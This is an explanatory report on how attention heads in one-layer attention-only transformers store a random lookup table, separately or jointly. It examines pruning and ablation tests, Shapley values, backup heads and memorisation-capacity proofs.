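# Do attention heads memorise independently? Separate and joint storage in small transformers and language models

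## The question and the model it was asked about

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, takes in text and scores every possible continuation. Its main components are attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each place separately. An attention layer usually contains several heads. Training can make a transformer memorise facts that it couldn't work out from a rule, such as which sport an athlete plays. If attention heads store some of these facts, they could do so in two ways. Each head might store its own share and produce the right answers for that share unaided. Or the right answer might appear only when the network adds the heads' outputs together, even though each output is useless or wrong by itself.

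Earlier research had traced the facts in large transformers mainly to the MLP layers. In "Visualizing small Attention-only Transformers", a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Léo Dana, a student of applied mathematics in Paris, asked whether attention can memorise as well, and whether the heads would then divide the memorisation among themselves. Dana examined this in a tiny model with three heads and a table of 25 entries. The post came out of an internship at Paris Dauphine University, and LessWrong's *Transformers* index dates it to 19 November 2024. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025) studies essentially the same architecture with proofs and larger experiments.

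### From tokens to scores

That architecture is a one-layer attention-only transformer, which has one layer of attention heads and no MLP. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a real language model and the numbers 1 to N here. Each token t has an embedding e(t), a list of d numbers that training adjusts. Each position s also has a vector pos_s, so that the same token gives a different input at different positions. The input at position s is x_s = e(t_s) + pos_s, where t_s is the token there. The model only has to predict what follows the token at the last position, S, so it computes its output from the vector at position S alone. This vector starts as x_S, and the heads add to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

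A head does its part in two steps, each with its own matrix. The query-key matrix W_QK determines how much weight each position gets. It produces a score for position s, the number x_S^T W_QK x_s, which depends on the last token and on the token at s. A function named softmax then turns the scores into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. In the second step the head takes the average of the vectors x_s with those weights and multiplies it by the value-output matrix W_OV. For head h, with weights a_s, the result is

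A_h(t) = W_OV (a_1 x_1 + … + a_S x_S)

and the model adds it to the residual stream. Each head has its own pair of matrices.

What remains is to turn the final vector into a prediction. The unembedding matrix W_U has one row per token in the vocabulary, and multiplying by it gives one number per token, the token's logit. The token with the largest logit is the model's answer. (A further softmax converts logits into probabilities, which training needs but which never changes the winner.) The whole model fits on one line:

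T(t) = W_U ( e(t_S) + pos_S + Σ_h A_h(t) )

Here t is the input sequence, T(t) is the list of N logits, and Σ_h means the sum over all heads. Since multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and then adding, the line also reads

T(t) = W_U ( e(t_S) + pos_S ) + Σ_h W_U A_h(t)

This second version makes Dana's question possible. Every term on the right is a complete list of N logits. The first is the skip term, which comes from the last token alone and bypasses the heads. Each of the others belongs to exactly one head, so we can check whether the largest entry in a single head's term is the correct next token.

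This is hard to see in standard descriptions of transformers, which stack the heads' results into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, show that the result is identical to a sum, and conclude that heads are independent and additive. "Independent" here means only that no head uses the output of another head in the same layer. A head's own list of logits may not make a sensible prediction, because training reduces an error that depends only on the total, T(t). Two heads whose lists are nonsense separately but correct when added together score exactly as well as two heads that are each correct on half the inputs.

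The clean split holds only because the model is so simple. In a deeper transformer, or in one with MLP layers, later components transform the running total again, so part of a head's influence passes through them and no longer appears as a separate term. Most real models also contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size. Dana moves it to directly after the token embedding, before the heads, so that it does not rescale the final sum. Large language models typically also apply it just before the unembedding. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measure heads' contributions in such models by treating the normalisation as a scaling factor. They note that this factor depends on the size of the whole residual stream and so varies a little from prompt to prompt. Because the factor is common to all tokens, it cannot change which one scores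 highest, but it makes the size of one head's contribution depend partly on the other heads.

### A table with no pattern

To find out who stores what, Dana needed a task in which storing is the only way to succeed. The input is a pair of tokens, and a function g assigns to each pair one correct next token. Dana and colleagues draw these next tokens at random. With a vocabulary of three tokens, K, L and M, one such table looks like this:

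| First token | Second token K | Second token L | Second token M |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | M | K | L |
| L | L | K | M |
| M | M | L | M |

Row K, column L holds K, so the pair "K, L" is followed by K. Row L, column K holds L, so "L, K" is followed by L. The ninth entry can't be worked out from the other eight. There are 19,683 possible tables for three tokens and about 3 × 10^17 for five, the number in Dana's post. The model is trained on all the pairs equally often, and there is no separate test set because there is nothing to generalise to.

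A pair counts as memorised when the correct token has the largest logit, by any margin. Accuracy is then the fraction of the table that the model has stored, apart from guessing, which gets one entry in N right when there are N tokens. Natural language seldom has only one right continuation. Dana and colleagues point out that "Arnold Schwarzenegger was a" can continue with "actor", "writer" or "bodybuilder", and a language model has to learn a probability for each. They study that version too, but having a single right token per input makes it much easier to test whether a particular head has stored the answer.

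The formula shows which parts of the model can store such a table. The skip term depends only on the second token, so it gives the same logits for every pair in a column. In the table above, it can at best favour the most common entry in each column (M, K and M), which gets six of the nine pairs right. That score is high only because the vocabulary is so small. In a random table over many tokens, even the most common entry fills a small part of its column.

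The rest has to come from the heads. For a pair of tokens, a head's list of logits is

a · u(t_1) + (1 − a) · v(t_2)

where a is the attention weight on the first token, u(t_1) is the list of logits the head would produce if all its weight lay on the first token, and v(t_2) is the same for the second. Both lists stay fixed however the tokens are combined. If a were constant too, the head could contribute nothing beyond one list for the first token plus another for the second. Elhage and colleagues make the general point with a thought experiment: freeze the attention weights, and the logits become a linear function of the tokens. Whatever a head knows about a pair *as a pair* therefore has to pass through a, one number between 0 and 1.

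### Two pictures of the same sum

In the independent-heads picture, each head alone predicts the right next token on its own share of the table and stays neutral on the rest, meaning that it raises all N logits equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the joint picture, the right token gets the highest logit only when the outputs of several heads are summed.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a model has two heads and a skip term of zero. The input is K followed by K, and the right answer in the table above is M.

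| Picture | Source of the logits | K | L | M | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent heads | Head 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | M |
| Independent heads | Head 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Independent heads | Sum | 0 | 0 | 4 | M |
| Joint | Head 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | K |
| Joint | Head 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | L |
| Joint | Sum | 3 | 3 | 4 | M |

Both models output M. In the joint model, head 1 alone gives K and head 2 alone gives L, but M scores highest when the heads are combined because it has the second-highest score in each.

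In the independent-heads picture, staying neutral on pairs outside its share is harder for a head than getting its own pairs right. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it always writes some average of the input vectors, transformed by W_OV, into the residual stream. To stay neutral on a pair, it has to make that average produce a flat list of logits, for example by putting all its weight on a token for which its own list is flat. It has to do this for every pair outside its share while still getting its own pairs right.

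A share, however, does not need a theme. In a random table it can be any set of entries, and heads in real language models do not always deal with a single subject either. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two halves of a split year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and connects line breaks to earlier line breaks.

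Joint storage does occur in trained models, and *Summing Up The Facts* gives an example from factual recall. When a language model has to say which country the Colosseum is in, some heads raise the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Rome and Italy. Others raise the logits of countries in general, including Italy and Spain. Both groups raise the logit of Italy. Chughtai and colleagues consider this the model's main way of recalling facts, and most of the individual mechanisms they isolate cannot do the task alone.

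*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a LessWrong post, describes an example closer to Dana's set-up, a one-layer attention-only model with two heads. The correct answer depends on two "signal" tokens somewhere in the input. When those tokens are 3 and 4, one head raises the logits of several answers that go with a 3, and the other does the same for a 4. Only the answer for 3 and 4 together gets a positive contribution from both heads. However, this task has some structure, because the order of the signal tokens does not matter and a fixed final token marks where the answer belongs. A random table lacks this structure, so the example shows that gradient training *can* arrive at a joint solution, but not what it does with Dana's task.

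Separate and joint storage are two ends of a range. A trained model might store part of its table in single heads and the rest jointly, or store the same entries in two heads.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

Dana calls the first picture "distributed learning", meaning that the examples are divided among the heads. Readers with a background in neural networks or cognitive science will probably take the phrase to mean the reverse, that each example is spread across many heads.

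Their usage goes back to the 1980s. In the model presented in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985), each memory trace is spread over many connections and each connection takes part in many traces. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with a local representation, which uses one computing element for each item, and states that one cannot point to a particular place in a distributed memory that holds a particular item. By that standard, a model in which head 2 alone knows what follows K and L is close to local, and the word "distributed" belongs to the joint picture. The toy-model post about signal tokens does use "distributed" in this older sense, for heads that must add up to the answer.

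Even the older sense is not fully settled. The thesis *Distributed Representation* criticises the varied ways researchers characterise the idea, and treats superposition, the representation of many contents over the same space, as its essential feature. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* distinguishes two ideas that share the label, composition and superposition, which have different consequences for how a network generalises.

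Whether storage is local or distributed also depends on the scale considered. Hinton and colleagues describe their own scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Different modules handle different kinds of thing, but within a module everything overlaps. The same could hold for heads. A head that alone stores a third of the table may still spread those entries across all the numbers in its two matrices, with no single number responsible for any one entry. The independent-heads picture concerns only how storage is divided between heads. This report uses the terms "independent-heads" and "joint" to make that clear, because "distributed" means different things to different writers.

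### Why pruning came into it

In the post, Dana bases the independent-heads picture on the familiar observation that engineers can prune large language models, that is, permanently remove some of their components, without making their predictions worse. Dana reasons that each head in the small model would likewise be a little circuit that computes its own next token. Because a single head has limited memory, the heads would divide the table, each concentrating on a subset of the pairs, and together they would reach 100% accuracy.

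The first half of that reasoning is plausible. If a network still works after losing a part, the remaining parts evidently do not need it, and that sounds like independence. The second half is hard to reconcile with the first. If one head alone holds a third of the table, removing that head loses that third, so it would be odd to expect that a model that divides its memory this way could be pruned with little loss.

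## What each picture predicts, and why pruning alone cannot decide

To tell whether lossless pruning supports the independent-heads picture, we need to know what each picture predicts when we remove a head. These predictions depend on what happens when the model adds the heads' logits together.

### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Take one head's list of logits and apply softmax to it, as though that head were the whole model. This gives a probability for each possible next token. Because e^(x + y) equals e^x · e^y, adding two lists of logits and then applying softmax gives the same result as multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the products so that they sum to one. For a model with H heads,

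p(y) = p_0(y) · p_1(y) · … · p_H(y) / Z

Here p(y) is the model's probability for next token y, p_h(y) is the probability from head h alone, p_0(y) is the probability from the skip term, and Z is the sum of the products over all tokens. The identity is exact for Dana's model, whatever its heads have learned.

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, calls a combination of this form a product of experts. The usual alternative is a mixture, which averages the experts' probabilities, so one bad expert does limited damage. In a product, a bad expert can rule out an answer by giving it a probability near zero, which is why *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion* (2014) describes experts as holding "veto" power.

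Independent heads must therefore be able to stay neutral, giving all N tokens the same probability, 1/N, on any pair outside their share. That factor multiplies every token's product equally and disappears in the rescaling. A head that favoured some token on every pair would interfere with whichever head stored the answer. In one of Hinton's demonstrations, each expert could stay neutral because it was a blend of a bell curve and a uniform distribution. The model needed only ten of its 15 experts, and the other five experts' distributions stayed broad.

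The other heads do not have to be perfectly neutral. If the head that stores a pair scores the right token 5 higher than every other token, the answer stays the same as long as the remaining heads together add less than 5 more to any wrong token's score than to the right token's.

Joint storage does not require neutrality. As Hinton points out, a product of experts can fit the data well even if every expert puts much of its probability on wrong answers, provided that different experts put it on different wrong answers. Suppose three heads score four possible answers. Each head gives the right answer a logit of 2, one wrong answer a logit of 3 and the other two a logit of 0, and the wrong answer with the logit of 3 differs from head to head. Each head alone then gives the right answer a probability of 25% and its highest-scoring wrong answer 68%. Averaging the three heads' probabilities would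 leave all four answers at about 25%, but multiplying them and renormalising gives the right answer 87%.

### How a softmax head stays neutral

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a head to produce almost no output. Several vectors can cancel out after W_OV transforms them, or the head can put nearly all its attention on a single token that W_OV maps to almost zero. The second way works because a weighted average of vectors can never be longer than the weighted average of their lengths. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this fact to explain the same behaviour in another type of language model.

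A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token can output almost nothing only if that token is harmless, meaning that its transformed vector is close to zero. Fesser and colleagues prove that if a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on one token and its output has length at most δ, then that token's transformed vector has length at most (δ + εV)/(1 − ε), where V is the length of the longest transformed vector. With 99% of the attention on the token, V = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.02. They also trained a single head to output zero for inputs with a certain feature and to reproduce all other inputs. In the runs they tested, training produced a token with a transformed vector near zero rather than a pattern of cancellation.

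Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studies one such task, in which the model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. The paper proves that any one-layer softmax model that does this with a small enough error must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. If the head attended to ordinary tokens there instead, W_OV would have to shrink them to almost nothing to keep the output near zero, and the head could not then output their average when the trigger appeared. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without attending to the first token at all. It uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists other forms of attention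 that drop this constraint, and there too the concentration on one token weakens or disappears.

Many heads in trained language models put most of their attention on the first token in this way, but Dana's model has no spare token, because it has only two positions and the answer depends on both. For the pair "K, L", a head's logits are a · u(K) + (1 − a) · v(L). If u(K) is a flat list, the head can stay neutral on any pair that begins with K by attending to the first token. But a flat list cannot help to pick an answer, so any answer the head gives on these pairs must be the one with the highest value in v for the second token. If M has the highest value in v(L), the head can only answer M to "K, L" or stay neutral.

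Cancellation avoids that restriction, but it requires u(K) and v(L) to point in exactly opposite directions, apart from a constant, and the attention weight to take the one value at which they cancel. Ran-Milo's theorem doesn't rule this out for a small table, because it assumes a first token without content and inputs from a continuous range. Still, a head that has to stay neutral on most of a random table has less freedom to answer the rest.

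### Four ways to store six inputs

A small example shows what removing heads does under different arrangements. The example model has three heads, four possible answers, six inputs and a skip term of zero. The second column lists logits, and every logit not listed is zero.

| Arrangement | What each head adds | All 3 heads | 2 heads (leave-one-out accuracy) | 1 head (solo accuracy) | No heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
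| Separate shares | 5 to the right answer on its own 2 inputs | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Copies | 5 to the right answer on all 6 inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Joint with slack | 2 to the right answer and 3 to a wrong one, different for each head | 100% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Joint without slack | 2 to the right answer and 5 to a wrong one, different for each head | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

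If each of the three heads stores its own two of the six inputs, one head alone gets those two right. On the other four inputs all answers tie, and guessing gets one right on average, for a total of three out of six. When one head is missing, the other two still get their four inputs right, and guessing on the last two adds half a correct answer on average, for a total of 4.5 out of six.

In the joint model with slack, one head alone gives the right answer a score of 2 and a wrong answer 3, so the wrong answer wins. Any two heads together give the right answer 4 and two wrong answers 3 each, so the right answer wins. Without slack, the right answer needs three heads to win (6 against 5), because two give it only 4 against 5.

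A model that loses no accuracy when a head is pruned could hold copies of its answers in different heads or store them jointly with some slack. A model with separate shares would lose a quarter of its accuracy, so the observation that led Dana to separate shares counts against them here.

The one exception is a model in which an idle head stores nothing and the other heads store separate shares of the table. Removing the idle head would lose no stored information, but we would learn nothing from it about how the other heads divide the table.

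Surviving heavy pruning is no better as evidence that heads memorise independently. Suppose a model has 12 heads and 13 possible answers, and for every input each head again adds 2 to the right answer's score and 3 to the score of a wrong answer, with a different wrong answer for each head. Any two heads together give the right answer a score of 4 and no wrong answer more than 3, so someone could remove any ten heads and the model would still answer every input correctly, although no head can answer even one input alone.

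### What guessing adds to solo accuracy

If the heads divide the table, their solo accuracies can add up to more than 1, because the heads also get some answers right by guessing. In the example they add up to 1.5, but Dana's test assumes they should add up to 1.

Let head h store a fraction s_h of the table, and let the fractions add up to 1. Alone, the head gets s_h right and one in N of the rest, so its solo accuracy is

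s_h + (1 − s_h)/N

Summing over H heads gives 1 + (H − 1)/N. With three heads and five tokens, as in Dana's model, the total should be 1.4 if the shares are separate.

This formula assumes that the skip term favours no output. In a trained model it usually favours one, which becomes the model's answer when a head is neutral. Every input lies outside the share of exactly H − 1 heads, so the total becomes 1 + (H − 1)b, where b is the accuracy of the model with all heads removed. The correction can be large. In a random table over five tokens, the most common entry in a column fills 46% of it on average. A skip term that always favoured that entry would raise the expected total for three heads to about 1.9.

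Even the corrected total is a weak test, because in the six-input example it is also 1.5 if one head stores the entire table and the other two are idle. To tell these cases apart, we need to know *which* inputs each head gets right.

### Tests that tell the arrangements apart

The table below gives several measurements that distinguish the four arrangements in the six-input example. The first two rows leave out lucky guesses. Interactions and Shapley values are in percentage points of accuracy.

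| Measurement | Separate shares | Copies | Joint with slack | Joint without slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that two heads both get right alone | none | all 6 | none | none |
| Inputs lost when one head is missing | its own 2 | none | none | all 6 |
| Interaction between two removals | 0 | 0 | +100 | −100 |
| Shapley values for a single input | 75, 0, 0 | 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25 |

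If heads store separate shares, different heads should get different inputs right alone, and removing a head should lose the same inputs that it got right alone. The agreement between these two sets of inputs matters more than either set by itself. To filter out guesses, one can count an input only if the head puts the right answer clearly ahead. With separate shares, the losses from removing each head in turn (25 points each) should also add up to the loss from removing all three (75 points). With copies or slack, the individual losses add up to zero, and without slack they add up to 300 points.

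Leave-one-out accuracy breaks one head in a working model, and solo accuracy restores one head to a model that has none. The two measurements complement each other because breaking and restoring a component can give different results, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains with logic gates. If an answer needs A *or* B, breaking either one changes nothing, whereas restoring either one to a broken model repairs it. If it needs A *and* B, breaking either one loses the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Copies behave like an OR gate, and joint storage without slack behaves like an AND gate. Joint storage with slack lies between them, since any two of the three heads are enough.

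**Interactions.** The interaction between two removals is the damage from removing both heads minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and extend it to larger groups. In the joint model with slack, removing one head does no damage and removing two does 100 points of damage, so the interaction is +100. For both copies and separate shares, the interaction is zero for every pair. Copies show damage only when all three heads are removed. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe a general weakness of single removals, which is that when two components do the same job, each looks unimportant until both are removed.

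In a one-layer model, the interaction between heads has to be measured in accuracy, because in logits it is always zero. Removing a head subtracts its contribution from the logits, and removing two heads subtracts both contributions, whether storage is separate or joint. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, that interactions vanish when everything after the components is affine, that is, linear apart from a constant. In deeper models, interactions can be large. For one task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their values on a different prompt did less damage than replacing those of only the 26 heads most involved in the task. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tried to predict the effect of removing new combinations of heads on the same task. Adding a single interaction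 term, between heads that write the right name and heads that work against them, cut the average prediction error from 0.386 to 0.259.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint payoff among players. A head's value is the average change in accuracy when it joins a group of other heads, taken over all orders in which the heads could join. *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020) uses it to choose which parts of a network to prune. If we apply it to the whole table, every head gets 25 points in all four arrangements, so Shapley values cannot distinguish them. This follows from two of the properties the paper lists. The values must add up to the total gain from having all heads, which is 75 points in the example, and heads with interchangeable roles must get equal values.

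Shapley values do help when they are computed separately for each input. With separate shares, one head gets all 75 points for a given input and the others get none, while the other three arrangements spread the points equally. Solo and leave-one-out accuracy then distinguish those three. The exact calculation requires the accuracy of every possible subset of heads, which is eight subsets for three heads. The multilingual model in *Shapley Head Pruning* has 144 heads and therefore 2^144 subsets, so Held and Yang (2022) estimated the values from random samples.

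**Stability across seeds.** A seed is the number that fixes the random starting point of training. Even if a model's heads learn separate shares of the table, a second run will probably divide it differently, because a random table has no natural division and the heads can swap roles. In each run, though, the shares should overlap little, and the entries lost when a head is pruned should match those it gets right alone. If this pattern appears in only one run out of many, it may be an accident.

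Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, show how to compare heads between training runs. They trained 26 kinds of small language model, including attention-only ones, several times each, and matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run. They measured similarity by how alike the two heads' attention patterns were over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. For a memorisation task, this method needs two changes. Heads should be compared by which inputs each one gets right, because two heads with similar attention may store different answers. The matching should also be one-to-one, because Bali and colleagues allow several heads in one run to match the same head in the other, which could hide differences in how the two runs divide the work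 among their heads.

### What "removing" a head means

All these tests depend on how the experimenter removes a head. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zero. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different, randomly chosen input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these methods with a fourth, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimises the model's error.

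*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Memorisation depends on the variation, since a constant cannot distinguish one input from another. But removing the constant can make heads look joint even when each stores its own inputs. Suppose the heads in the example have separate shares, but head 1 also adds 6 to answer K on every input and head 2 subtracts 6 from it. The two constants cancel, so the full model works as before. If we zero head 2, K keeps its extra 6, which beats the 5 for any other right answer, and the model outputs K for every input. Mean ablation avoids this problem because it leaves the −6 in place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects more generally that zero is an arbitrary value, because nothing in training makes it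 neutral.

Resample ablation addresses a different worry. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zero and mean ablation both put the model in a state that no real input produces. Resampling replaces a head's output with its output on another input, which is at least a real output. But this has a drawback when heads store separate shares. If head 1 stores the current input, head 2 should be neutral, but one time in three the replacement comes from an input that head 2 stores. Head 2 then adds 5 to the answer for that other input. That answer is usually wrong for the current input, and when it is, it ties with head 1's correct answer. If the answers are evenly spread, this removes one-eighth of the accuracy on inputs that head 2 does not store. Resampling can therefore make separate heads look entangled. For a small memorisation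 model, it is safest to report mean and zero ablation side by side and to distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

### When later layers compensate

In a one-layer model, the remaining heads cannot respond when one is removed, so any accuracy that survives was already present in the sum of their outputs. This need not hold in deeper models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer changed its behaviour and partly made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random components during training and so might encourage backups.

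Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how far that logit fell when they removed the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Possibly 30% of it came from the final layer normalisation, because removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream and the normalisation then scales up what remains. This part of the repair distorts measurements in logits but not in accuracy.

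Genuine backup heads are more of a problem. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads contribute much of the signal for that name. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, Mary's lead over John changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight other heads took over. Removing all eleven heads at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to a useless head in every measurement that examines one head at a time in the intact model.

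A positive interaction in a deep model therefore has two possible explanations. Either the heads stored the answer jointly, with slack, or one head produced it alone while a backup stayed inactive until the experimenter removed that head. Freezing the other heads at their original outputs during the removal distinguishes the two. Slack remains, because it was already part of the sum, but a backup cannot switch on. When Gong and colleagues froze the heads their method had identified as backups, Mary's lead dropped sharply.

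## Proofs of how much a layer of heads can store

Unlike experiments that remove heads, proofs about how much a layer can store don't need a trained model. Several groups have proved that a layer of a given size can memorise at least a certain number of examples, usually by writing down weights that achieve this. These results are lower bounds, so the layer may be able to hold many more. Training may not find the weights used in a proof, but each construction shows how heads could share a memory, so we can check whether any of its heads would give the right answer alone.

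### Adding heads one at a time

Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, study a single attention layer without a skip term. Each example consists of n context vectors, a query vector and a label. The query does the work of the last token in Dana's model, in that each head scores the context vectors against it. The labels can be any real numbers, and the layer has to reproduce them exactly. They prove that H heads can store at least

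H(r − 1) + 1

examples, where r is the smaller of the context size n and the head dimension d_h. The head dimension is the length of the short vectors to which a head reduces the query and the context before comparing them. With eight heads, a context of 32 vectors and a head dimension of at least 32, the guarantee is 8 × 31 + 1 = 249 examples.

The theorem requires the context vectors within each example to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Any n query vectors, taken across examples, must also be linearly independent.

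Once the attention weights are fixed, each head turns an example into one average of its context vectors. Joining the H averages end to end gives one long row of numbers for each example. The layer's output is a linear function of that row, with coefficients set by the value matrices. If the rows for all the examples are linearly independent, the linear equations for the value matrices have a solution whatever the labels are. So the proof only requires attention weights that make the rows independent.

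Mahdavi and colleagues do this by adding heads one at a time. The first head handles r examples, and each further head adds r − 1 new ones. But a new head also acts on all the earlier examples and might undo their independence. To prevent this, they build its query-key matrix as a sum, W* + cW⁺. On the new examples, W⁺ gives every context vector a score of zero, so attention depends only on W*, which they can tune freely. On the earlier examples, W⁺ gives the context vectors different scores. When c is large, these differences outweigh anything W* contributes, and the softmax saturates, putting nearly all the weight on the top-scoring vector. Tuning the head for the new examples therefore cannot change its attention on the earlier ones.

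The proof does not show that heads memorise independently, although it describes each head as individually "responsible" for its r − 1 examples. A saturated head stays neutral only if the vector it attends to is harmless, and nothing in the proof ensures that. The last step also solves for the value matrices of all the heads together, requiring only that the heads' outputs sum to the label.

An invented example with two heads and two context vectors, x_1 and x_2, shows how much this leaves undetermined. Here r = 2, so the guarantee covers three examples. All three have the same context but different queries. Head 1 is responsible for examples A and B, and head 2 for example C. Head 1 attends to x_1 on A and x_2 on B, and happens to attend to x_1 again on C. Head 2 is saturated on x_1 for A and B, and attends to x_2 on C. The labels are 5, 2 and 9. The table gives two of the infinitely many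 solutions, with head 1's output written before head 2's.

| Example | Label | One solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 + 0 | 2 + 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 + 0 | −1 + 3 |
| C | 9 | 5 + 4 | 2 + 7 |

In the left-hand solution, head 1 is right by itself on both of its examples, but head 2 outputs 4 for C, which is correct only when added to head 1's 5. In the right-hand solution, neither head is right on any example by itself. This attention pattern makes it impossible to divide the examples cleanly between the heads, because head 1 treats A and C identically, so if it outputs 5 for A, it also outputs 5 for C. Both solutions satisfy the theorem, but removing head 2 makes the layer wrong on one example in the left-hand solution and on all three in the right-hand one.

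The example also shows where the "− 1" comes from. A head has n attention weights, but they sum to one, so it has only n − 1 free numbers per example. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that when all examples share a context, as they do here, no choice of attention weights can make more than H(n − 1) + 1 rows independent.

### Dividing the tokens instead of the answers

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) starts from a task closer to recalling facts. Each input contains a subject token, such as France, and a relation token, such as capital, among noise tokens, and every input ends with the same end-of-sequence token. The model has to output the matching answer.

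Their heads store information in what they call a linear associative memory. To link a token with embedding e to an answer with embedding u, they add the matrix u eᵀ to the head's value-output matrix. Multiplying the resulting matrix by e then returns u plus small contributions from the other stored links. These contributions stay small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. One matrix can therefore hold many more links than it has rows, though every answer contains some noise.

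The construction divides the subject and relation tokens among the heads, so that each head has a group containing only subjects or only relations. A head attends to a token from its group if the input contains one. Otherwise, it attends to the end-of-sequence token, which its value-output matrix maps to exactly zero. Unlike the construction of Mahdavi and colleagues, this one therefore gives heads with no matching token something to attend to without affecting the output. For any input, only two heads contribute, one for the subject and one for the relation.

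An active head, however, returns a superposition of *all* the answers that go with its token, not just the correct one. For example, a layer might have one head for each of four tokens, two of them countries (France and Japan) and two of them relations (capital and currency). For the capital of France, the logits might be as follows (the numbers are invented but within the error that Nichani and colleagues allow).

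| Source of the logits | Paris | Tokyo | euro | yen | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France head | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | euro |
| capital head | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | Tokyo |
| Japan and currency heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Sum | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.1 | Paris |

The proof guarantees that an active head scores every compatible answer between 4/5 and 6/5, and every other token between −1/5 and 1/5. The right answer is compatible with both tokens, so it gets at least 8/5 in total. A wrong answer is compatible with at most one, so it gets at most 7/5. A single head can separate Paris from the euro only by luck, so the storage is joint. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models asked about the Colosseum.

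Pruning could easily mislead us into thinking that the heads of such a model store separate shares of the table. If we ignore the noise and let every compatible answer score exactly 1, the model without the France head still gets both Japanese facts right but has to guess between two answers for each French one, so its accuracy is 75%. Removing any other single head also leaves 75%, and the errors are always on the two facts that mention that head's token. But the shares aren't separate, because the France head alone never puts a right answer clearly ahead, and every fact is affected by the loss of either of two heads. The four individual losses of 25 percentage points add up to 100, while removing all the heads at once lowers accuracy by 75.

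The construction assumes that different relations have entirely different answers. For example, no capital is also a currency, so only one answer can fit both France and capital. A random table violates this assumption. In a random table over 50 tokens, with the first token as the subject and the second as the relation, about 19 wrong tokens would appear in both the row and the column of any given pair, and all of them would tie with the right one. Real facts often satisfy the assumption, so the construction is more relevant to factual recall in language models than to Dana's table.

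Where the assumption holds, the layer needs, up to logarithmic factors, an embedding dimension at least as large as both the number of relations and the number of answers per relation, and the heads' dimensions must add up to at least the number of subject and relation tokens. If there are at least as many relations as answers per relation, the number of attention parameters only has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Nichani and colleagues also give a version in which the heads only pass on the subject and relation embeddings, and an MLP layer stores the facts.

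### Counting dimensions

Neither theorem covers the model in Dana's post. For Mahdavi and colleagues, the obstacle is the query. All pairs that end in the same token have the same query vector, and two equal vectors are not linearly independent. Their theorem has a weaker version for such cases, but here it guarantees only a single example. (They show that one earlier attention layer, by mixing the context into the query, can repair this.)

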